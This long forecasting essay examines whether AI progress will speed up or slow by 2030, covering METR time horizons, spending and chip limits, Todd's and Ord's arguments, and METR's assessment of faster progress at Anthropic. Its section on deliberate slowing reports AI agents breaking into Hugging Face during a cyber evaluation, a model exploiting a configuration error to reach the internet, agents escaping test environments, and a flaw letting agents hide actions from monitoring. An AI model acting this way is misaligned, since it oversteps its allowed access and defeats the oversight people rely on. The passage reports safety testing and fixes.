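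Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and doubts that we can learn much from the benchmark. He calls METR's sample of timed people exceedingly small and biased, and the tasks unrealistic. The original paper acknowledges much of the second criticism. Its tasks involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. These are good reasons to doubt the number of hours, but weaker reasons to doubt the growth, because newer models did far better on similar tasks than models released three years earlier.

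Time horizons can be very different outside software. METR (2026) puts horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found roughly exponential growth in other fields as well, which supports a general trend, but forecasters can't use the software trend alone to predict when models will be able to do office work.

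### METR's new tasks and measures

METR had begun trying other measures before it updated its chart. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one of them, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had made 82 improvements since May 2024 and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

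Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. This measure avoids some problems with time horizons, because it isn't limited by the length of the longest available task and every cost is in dollars. But it covers only one contest, and METR regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain.

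In September, METR (2026) used only five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The tasks included a low-budget version of the speedrun and a test of conceptual reasoning.

The larger update came on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and also describes those abilities as getting harder to measure. It reports time horizons and a new index, the MCI, which is presumably METR's counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR kept the same basic method but added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, so the update probably does more to address the shortage of long tasks than the shortage of human timings.

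Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

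The failure to design evaluations is the more informative result for forecasting automated research, because deciding what to test is a large part of a researcher's job. However, this result relies on one organisation's staff judging what was useful to them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was unsurprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed. Models may keep improving at different speeds on work that a program can check and work that it can't, because the first kind is easier to train on.

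### Benchmark tasks and real work

On the same day, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do in an actual job. By his reading of figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI, models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward because researchers sometimes give the AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and its tools sometimes break.

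Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its workplace figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its workplace figure. The horizon in the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario comes out more than 100 times too high. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or the scenario implied.

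OpenAI's *Research acceleration* offers a way to check this because it reports the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own in each of two length groups. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve to those shares, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the groups' typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
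| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's, even without his adjustment, and had hardly changed since March. However, it is extrapolated a long way, from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's recent trend. OpenAI's figures therefore support Naam on how short workplace horizons are, but only the less reliable 80% estimates support his claim that the gap is widening.

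The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, had METR horizons of 5.7 hours at 50% and 54 minutes at 80%, about seven and four times the implied workplace horizons for that month. The true gap was larger if OpenAI's researchers had stronger unreleased models, as they may have. The 33-fold gap comes from comparing the October workplace figure with a benchmark horizon that Naam inferred and METR had not measured.

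Naam took Google's figure from a chart in the Gemini 4 Argon release. The chart covers a single period, so the figure is less informative about growth.

Some of the gap is what METR would have expected. The people it timed were new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates of human time reflect its own experts, this difference could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR had also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits this. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run OpenAI's models for users.

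A constant gap would also only delay the dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam recognises this, and so rests much of his case on the gap growing. OpenAI's researchers may also give the models harder tasks of the same length as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were improving on any fixed set of tasks.

Short horizons for unsupervised work don't rule out a large effect on research either. A researcher can break up a project, give the pieces to a model, check each one and still finish much sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes the faster progress mainly to AI assisting people.

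### Whether the trend should bend upward

A straight line on METR's chart already represents exponential growth, but some forecasters expect the line to curve upward. In the OECD's accelerating scenario, for example, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Under that assumption, starting from 16 hours in March 2026 with a first doubling of four months, models would reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a work-year in about December 2027. If every doubling took four months, they would reach it in July 2028.

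The pace of progress changed fairly clearly once in the period up to 2026. Epoch AI finds that METR's horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024, six months after the change in Epoch's own index. Reasoning models appeared around that time, so this could have been a one-off shift to a faster exponential trend, but it could also have been the start of continuing acceleration. METR compared several shapes using models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. But most of the faster period came after that test. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tries different shapes in a single statistical model of tasks and horizons, and finds that the data are insufficient to tell which is right.

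One reason to expect a bend is that METR times only people who finish a task, so its comparison ignores human failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that there is little reason to think people would succeed even half the time at very long tasks of any difficulty. Suppose that the best engineers complete only 30% of some set of year-long projects. A model that equalled them would have a 50% horizon of less than a year on those projects. If its horizon were instead measured against the human success rate, it would have no upper limit, and a chart of horizons measured this way would have to shoot upward at some point before models matched people at every length. This is a good argument about how to interpret very long horizons, but it does not show that METR's own line will bend.

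Another reason is that AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's Anthropic study as evidence that this has begun and sees no clear bottleneck that would stop it. If it has begun, doubling times should keep falling, and the horizons of models released in 2027 should be well above the trend line for a four-month doubling time.

The way models have been improving gives reasons to doubt the extrapolation. Epoch AI found that the faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Very long tasks are harder to train on, because each attempt takes longer, costs more and still produces only one result to learn from, and because a project that takes a person a year seldom has a known correct answer. If Kokotajlo is right that companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning, progress could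 slow as easily as speed up. If the doubling time returned to seven months, models would not reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a working year until 2030, even if nothing else slowed progress.

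## Projecting computing power, money and electricity to 2030

AI companies multiplied their spending on chips throughout the years that METR's trend line covers, and if that growth stops, the line will probably not stay straight. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examines how much further the growth can go.

In its report, Epoch AI assumes that computation determines the pace of AI progress, and that new algorithms matter mostly because they let developers use more computation. For each resource that training requires, it extends recent growth to 2030 and looks for reasons the growth might stop sooner.

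| | Growth per year | Projection for 2030 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | 4–5× | 10²⁹ operations, about 1,000 times the largest runs of 2025 | No public estimate |
| Hardware for one leading training cluster | 1.9× | About $200 billion | No estimate for one cluster; four companies plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in total |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1× | About 10 gigawatts | No estimate for one run; the largest AI data centre has about 0.95 gigawatts |
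| Total capacity of installed AI chips | 2.3× | About 64 times the 2025 level (2.3⁵) | Nvidia's quarterly sales are up 106% on a year earlier |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | About 3× | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $135 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Training data | 2.7× | More than all public human-written text | No public estimate |

The factor of 1,000 is five years of fourfold annual growth (4⁵ = 1,024). Most of the past growth came from running more chips at once, and Epoch AI expects this to continue, with companies spreading single training runs over several data centres. It doesn't expect runs to get much longer. A company that starts a very long run risks finishing behind a rival that started later with better chips and algorithms.

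Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could ease what at first looks like the tightest limit, the supply of training data. Developers could use up the stock of public human-written text, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, before 2027. Images, video and audio might make the stock ten times larger, but if data use grows 2.7× a year, that would add only 2.3 years. Epoch AI's projection relies more on synthetic data. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems into trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. Data could still run short for work that only people can judge.

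### How the inputs compare in 2026

The capital spending figure comes from guidance issued by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in October in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of that money goes on things other than AI, but Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 alone, so a $200 billion cluster in 2030 no longer looks far-fetched. Microsoft has already cut its spending plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

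Power is also roughly on schedule. If the largest training run needs 10 gigawatts in 2030, and that requirement grows 2.1× a year, the largest run of 2026 should need about half a gigawatt. Colossus 2, built by xAI, could supply nearly twice that. It came first in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts.

The report's figures for AI's share of world electricity are less reliable. It gives 1.2% for 2030 in one place and 2.4% in another. The higher figure comes from a worked example that starts at 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and doubles every year. Seven doublings by 2030 would make 1,280 terawatt-hours, nearly 5% of the projected world total, but the report stops at 640. The lower figure is close to what slower growth of 1.6× a year would produce, a rate the report uses elsewhere for AI as a whole.

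Revenue has grown faster than projected. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold. Now that Anthropic has caught up, it may not be able to keep growing by taking customers from OpenAI. The six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

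Nvidia's revenue is a rough check on the demand for chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would eventually need annual revenue of about $200 billion to justify its share price. Fortune reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026.

The whole projection depends on training computation, but there appears to be no public estimate of it for any of the leading models of late 2026. Claude Mythos is priced at about five times as much as earlier models, and Todd infers from this that it may be about five times as large. That would fit the trend, but prices also reflect what customers will pay.

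### From computation to capabilities

Epoch AI predicts what models will be able to do by extrapolating their scores on benchmarks where they are already improving. This gives a minimum estimate, because it leaves out every task on which models have not yet begun to improve. The report does not try to predict when AGI will arrive.

On this basis, models would solve SWE-bench, a set of well-defined software problems, in 2026 and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take people hours, in 2027. They could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027, and by 2030 they would answer open-ended questions about biology experiments, though that date is much less certain. Scientists in every field would have assistants at least as useful as programmers had in 2025, which would probably raise their productivity at desk work by 10–20%. Laboratory work would lag behind, and any drug that regulators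 approve by 2030 was already in development in 2025, so AI is unlikely to have contributed much to it.

The mathematics forecast was too cautious. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026. The report also gave autonomously proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which models had shown no progress, but a year later they had solved hundreds of open problems. The software forecast is harder to score because OpenAI stopped using the standard version of SWE-bench in February 2026, after its auditors found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems they examined.

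These misses suggest that the inputs are easier to predict than the capabilities. Even on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, training computation accounts for less than half of the variation in scores between models (R² = 0.45). An exact forecast of the computation used to train the 2030 models would therefore still leave their capabilities uncertain.

Epoch AI sees three credible reasons why progress could depart from the trend by 2030. Progress would slow if investors lost confidence or governments regulated tightly, or if chips or electricity ran short. It would accelerate if AI took over enough of AI research to speed that research up. Epoch AI judged none of these likely enough to change its baseline.

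### Why the inputs cannot keep growing

Fitzgerald's four companies spent 84% as much in the third quarter as in all of 2024, so their 2024 total was about $250 billion. Reaching $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their guidance, would mean growth of 71% a year. That $730 billion is 0.6% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. The table shows how many more years their spending could grow at 71% before reaching larger shares of world output, if world output grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

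| Share of world output | Years at 71% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 13.1 |
| 25% | 7.6 | 17.4 |

Total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of world output. Four companies will not be spending that much in 2034, so growth at the current rate must end within about seven years, and most likely well before that. Including the companies that this count leaves out would make the dates earlier. If they doubled the total, each date in the 71% column would come about 17 months sooner.

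The companies are already straining to pay. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together invested $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in during the third quarter of 2026, whereas a year earlier they had positive free cash flow of $36.4 billion. Microsoft's cash flow was still positive. Meta planned to raise nearly $100 billion by selling shares. In Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, Musk says that lenders have almost entirely cut off companies with no substantial income outside AI data centres, though he is not a neutral source because he runs one of their competitors.

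Spending may still rise. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be about 59% more than the four companies' 2026 guidance, although the bank may be counting a slightly different group.

Revenue from AI would eventually have to cover this spending. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $135 billion trebled every year while capital spending grew at 71%, revenue would catch up with spending after three years, when each would be about $3.6 trillion. This calculation is crude, since cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways, but it shows roughly how much revenue investors are counting on. Epoch AI regards such sums as justifiable if AI can do a large share of remote work. It cites a simple economic model in which one big enough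 training run automates all work, and the best level of AI investment is more than 10% of world output.

Chips impose a separate limit. Computation in the largest training runs has been growing 4–5× a year, but the total capacity of installed AI chips has been growing only 2.3× a year. Epoch AI points out that runs had room to grow faster than total capacity because a single run used only about 2.5% of it in 2025. At 4× a year, the largest run of 2030 would occupy about 40% of the world's AI chips, and at 5× it would need 120% of them. Once a run used all the chips, later runs could grow no faster than total capacity, unless they lasted longer.

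The stock of computing power would grow much more slowly once spending levelled off. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves about 1.3× a year. With spending growing 71% a year, the computation companies can buy grows about 2.2× a year, so a tenfold increase takes just under three years. If spending only kept pace with world output, computation would grow about 1.4× a year, and the same increase would take more than seven years.

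### Todd's argument that 2030 is a turning point

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concludes from limits like these that the years around 2030 are unusually important. In early 2025 he expected growth in computation to slow between 2028 and 2032, partly because he thought each new generation of models cost about ten times as much to train as the last. He also pointed to limits on electricity and on production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips. He thought TSMC could fairly easily make five times as many AI chips, but that making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.

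The supply of researchers has a similar limit. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Discoveries get harder as researchers make the easy ones, so keeping up a steady pace of progress requires more and more of them. Slower growth in computation would also mean those researchers could run fewer experiments.

Todd therefore sees a race between AI's improvement and the slowdown in its inputs. If AI becomes good enough to contribute substantially to AI research before the inputs slow, it can replace the missing growth in people and perhaps in computation, and progress continues or accelerates. If it doesn't, progress slows, and so the chance of reaching that point in any later year falls. He put the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, though he said his own estimate moved between 30% and 80%. He estimated that if growth fell to 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3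 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. That is about right if 50% a year is the combined improvement in computation and algorithms. If each improved by 50% a year, the leap would take about seven years.

Todd's argument about inputs is strong, and spending in 2026 strengthens it because companies have approached the limit faster than he expected. The claim that there are only two outcomes is weaker. AI could make researchers moderately more productive, which would offset only part of the slowdown, and Todd allows for mixed cases like this. How much AI research can make up for slower hardware growth depends on how much new ideas require new experiments. Researchers try to estimate this with models of AI speeding up its own development.

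Todd's own timeline had shortened by spring 2026. Todd thought that something like AGI and an intelligence explosion would probably follow in three or four years if existing trends continued, and could come in one or two if they accelerated.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI governance at Oxford, expects trouble sooner because he thinks companies are running out of good ways to turn computation into more capable models.

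His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, letting the model use 100 times more computation per answer raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Companies could afford this inefficiency at first because they were doing so little reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total training bill. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total bill 5.5 times as large. In late 2025 Ord thought the leading companies were close to this point.

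Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning also comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. A company pays for training once, but it pays for long reasoning every time somebody uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to measure the effect on cost using METR's data. He calculated a kind of hourly wage by dividing the cost of an AI attempt by the time a person would need for the task. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, about the same as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its time horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it failed half the time. Ord warns that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the true costs could be several times lower. He also had data on only a few models.

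If costs per hour keep rising, METR's chart shows what AI can do at almost any price, and affordable AI falls further behind it. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onward, because reinforcement learning could still grow somewhat at low cost and many new chips were about to arrive. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026, and its absence is weak evidence against his forecast. He also expects time horizons to slow later than most measures, since METR largely ignores cost.

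Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. The price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5–10 each year, as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, shorten their reasoning and buy better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen by about two-thirds. If prices fell tenfold each year, the most optimistic rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

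Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had few points for estimating a slope. In other, much smaller experiments, a better training algorithm more than doubled the gain from the same increase in reinforcement learning.

The two positions on cost are compatible. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had dropped very fast, but also that much of the progress at the frontier had depended on more expensive models. The effect on affordability depends on how fast prices fall compared with how fast the cost of the best models rises. If a new ability costs ten times too much at launch and prices fall 5–10× a year, it becomes affordable after a delay of 12 to 17 months. But if each year's best models also cost three times as much per hour of human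 work as the previous year's, the delay grows by six to eight months every year, and affordable AI improves at only about 60–70% of the speed of the best AI. Nobody has yet measured well how fast the best models' cost per hour of human work is changing.

Prices in 2026 gave Ord some support. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips, which used to fall about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* says a shortage of computing power is likely. The shortage would make the best models more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller models, which would soon catch up.

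### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments can also choose to slow down, and some companies briefly did in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, cites that incident and early signs that the upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

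OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments, and some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says that it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not checked the fixes.

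These pauses hardly affect a forecast for 2030. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days, about a fifth of a doubling if time horizons double every four months, and covered only part of its work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra made customers wait only a little longer, since OpenAI had planned to release it in October and its successor came out in November. By contrast, a year-long halt would, at the same doubling time, leave time horizons at an eighth of what they would otherwise have been, at least until developers caught up somewhat by using the chips and ideas accumulated in the meantime.

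Nobody has committed to anything like that. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Evaluators could find a reason to stop, but their presence alone does not slow development. The AI Futures Project had gone further in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulation. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

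The US government was mostly unwilling to require a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press quoted President Trump as saying in late September that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes". Days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. An agreement between them to slow down would probably need something like that channel, but they have not announced such an agreement.

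Most forecasts based on trends leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Anyone who extends METR's trend line assumes that companies will keep training at the usual pace. Epoch AI names tight regulation as a reason its baseline could fail but gives no probability for it, and Todd treats a regulatory crackdown as one of several things that could delay investment by years. Ord's slowdown would happen without anybody choosing it, so a deliberate one would add to it. Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, are asked when a system will exist, so their answers should already allow for the chance that somebody stops its development.

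## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, less than eight weeks after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about the size of the change and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Most, but not all, of the team accepted the doubling.

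METR had not expected this. Discoveries get harder to make, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a large acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### What METR examined

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about fifteen interviews, but Anthropic excluded some particularly sensitive topics. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so the assessment relies on scores that Anthropic supplied.

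METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How to measure a change of pace

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models improve steadily, their scores lie near a straight line when plotted against time, and the slope of the line is the pace in points per year. To look for a change in pace, METR fits two lines that meet at a chosen date, October 2025. With t counted from that date, the score is a + bt before it and a + ct after it, and the acceleration is c ÷ b. METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic would have needed roughly two years to make the past year's progress.

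Small errors can change such a ratio quite a lot. The table shows the effect of a three-point error in one score, using invented scores for an imaginary company.

| | March 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 | Earlier points per year | Later points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as measured | 130 | 149 | 172 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 1.9 |
| First score was too low | 133 | 149 | 172 | 10.1 | 23.0 | 2.3 |
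| Middle score was too low | 130 | 152 | 172 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| Last score was too high | 130 | 149 | 169 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 1.7 |

An error in the middle matters most, because a low score at the bend makes the first line too shallow and the second too steep. Using many models reduces the effect of any one score, but not the effect of an error shared by all the models from around that time.

METR has a similar worry about its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case the real acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the higher estimate would still be roughly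 right.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind the leader and overtakes it has to improve faster than the leader for a while, even if the leader's pace never changes. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the leading public score on Epoch AI's index rose barely faster than before. METR acknowledges reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If that explains much of the ratio, Anthropic's growth should slow now that its models are among the best. METR's study can't rule this out for the industry as a whole, because it had no comparable access to other companies' unreleased models.

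The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Those assumptions probably matter most at the top of the scale. Indices of this kind normally use an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 97% to 99% on a test counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 75%, because each roughly triples the odds of success. Anthropic's models were close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, so small differences near 100% may have strongly affected the recent slope.

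### Why the unreleased models matter

Anyone basing a forecast on the 1.9 also needs to know whether progress sped up or jumped once. Suppose the imaginary company gained 11 points in a single jump in late 2025 and then kept improving by 12 points a year. After a year it would have gained 23 points in total, the same as if its pace had risen to 23 points a year. In the second year it would gain only 12 points, rather than the 23 it would gain at the faster pace.

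The public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos. METR could add three unreleased models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October. METR could place them on the same timeline as the others by using the day most Anthropic employees gained access to each model. This also avoids a distortion from release dates, which make progress look slower than it is if a company starts holding its models back for longer.

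The newer models made a lasting change more plausible. Mowshowitz says they raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a system card (a safety document that accompanies a model) for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models. Still, three models finished within about four months are limited evidence of a new trend, and they presumably share many training methods.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

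METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Computation still contributes a great deal to progress, but if it grew no faster after October 2025 than before, it can't explain why the second line is steeper.

Several other possible causes remain. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

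The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace, not of all its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it (2 ÷ 1.2). If the pace rose only to 1.4, the same 80% would mean progress was about 1.3 times as fast with AI, the top of the range Greenblatt expected.

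People still direct the work. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because setting up a single idea could take a day or two, but that with AI they test far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life", and METR thinks autonomous work may play a larger role soon.

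METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within twelve months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computation for training or experiments. METR wasn't confident in this finding either, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. The finding is compatible with the limits on chips and money that Epoch AI and Todd expect around 2030, because a company can have enough of both for a year and still run short later.

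METR says it could be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, automation is continuing, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects. It could also be overestimating the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to Anthropic's slow start, or to the fact that AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. AECI's limited coverage is probably the most important of these for forecasts of automated research. In METR's tests published two weeks later, models were still poor at designing useful evaluations, and AECI could grow twice as fast without any improvement in such work.

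### Why staff reports are weak evidence

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these numbers as very loose evidence.

A 12-fold gain in someone's own work could come with a much smaller gain in the pace of research. Suppose a researcher spends half of a project's time working and half waiting for training runs. If the work takes a twelfth of the time and the waiting stays the same, the project finishes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra experiments will also be ones that researchers previously skipped because they didn't look promising.

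It is also unclear what people mean by "12 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for an earlier staff figure of four times. Under this definition, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, writing and thinking. An employee who votes for "4×" after watching a model finish one tedious job quickly is probably not comparing those two situations. The post considers a fourfold gain in this strict sense very unlikely.

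People can even be wrong about whether AI helps. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' error is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

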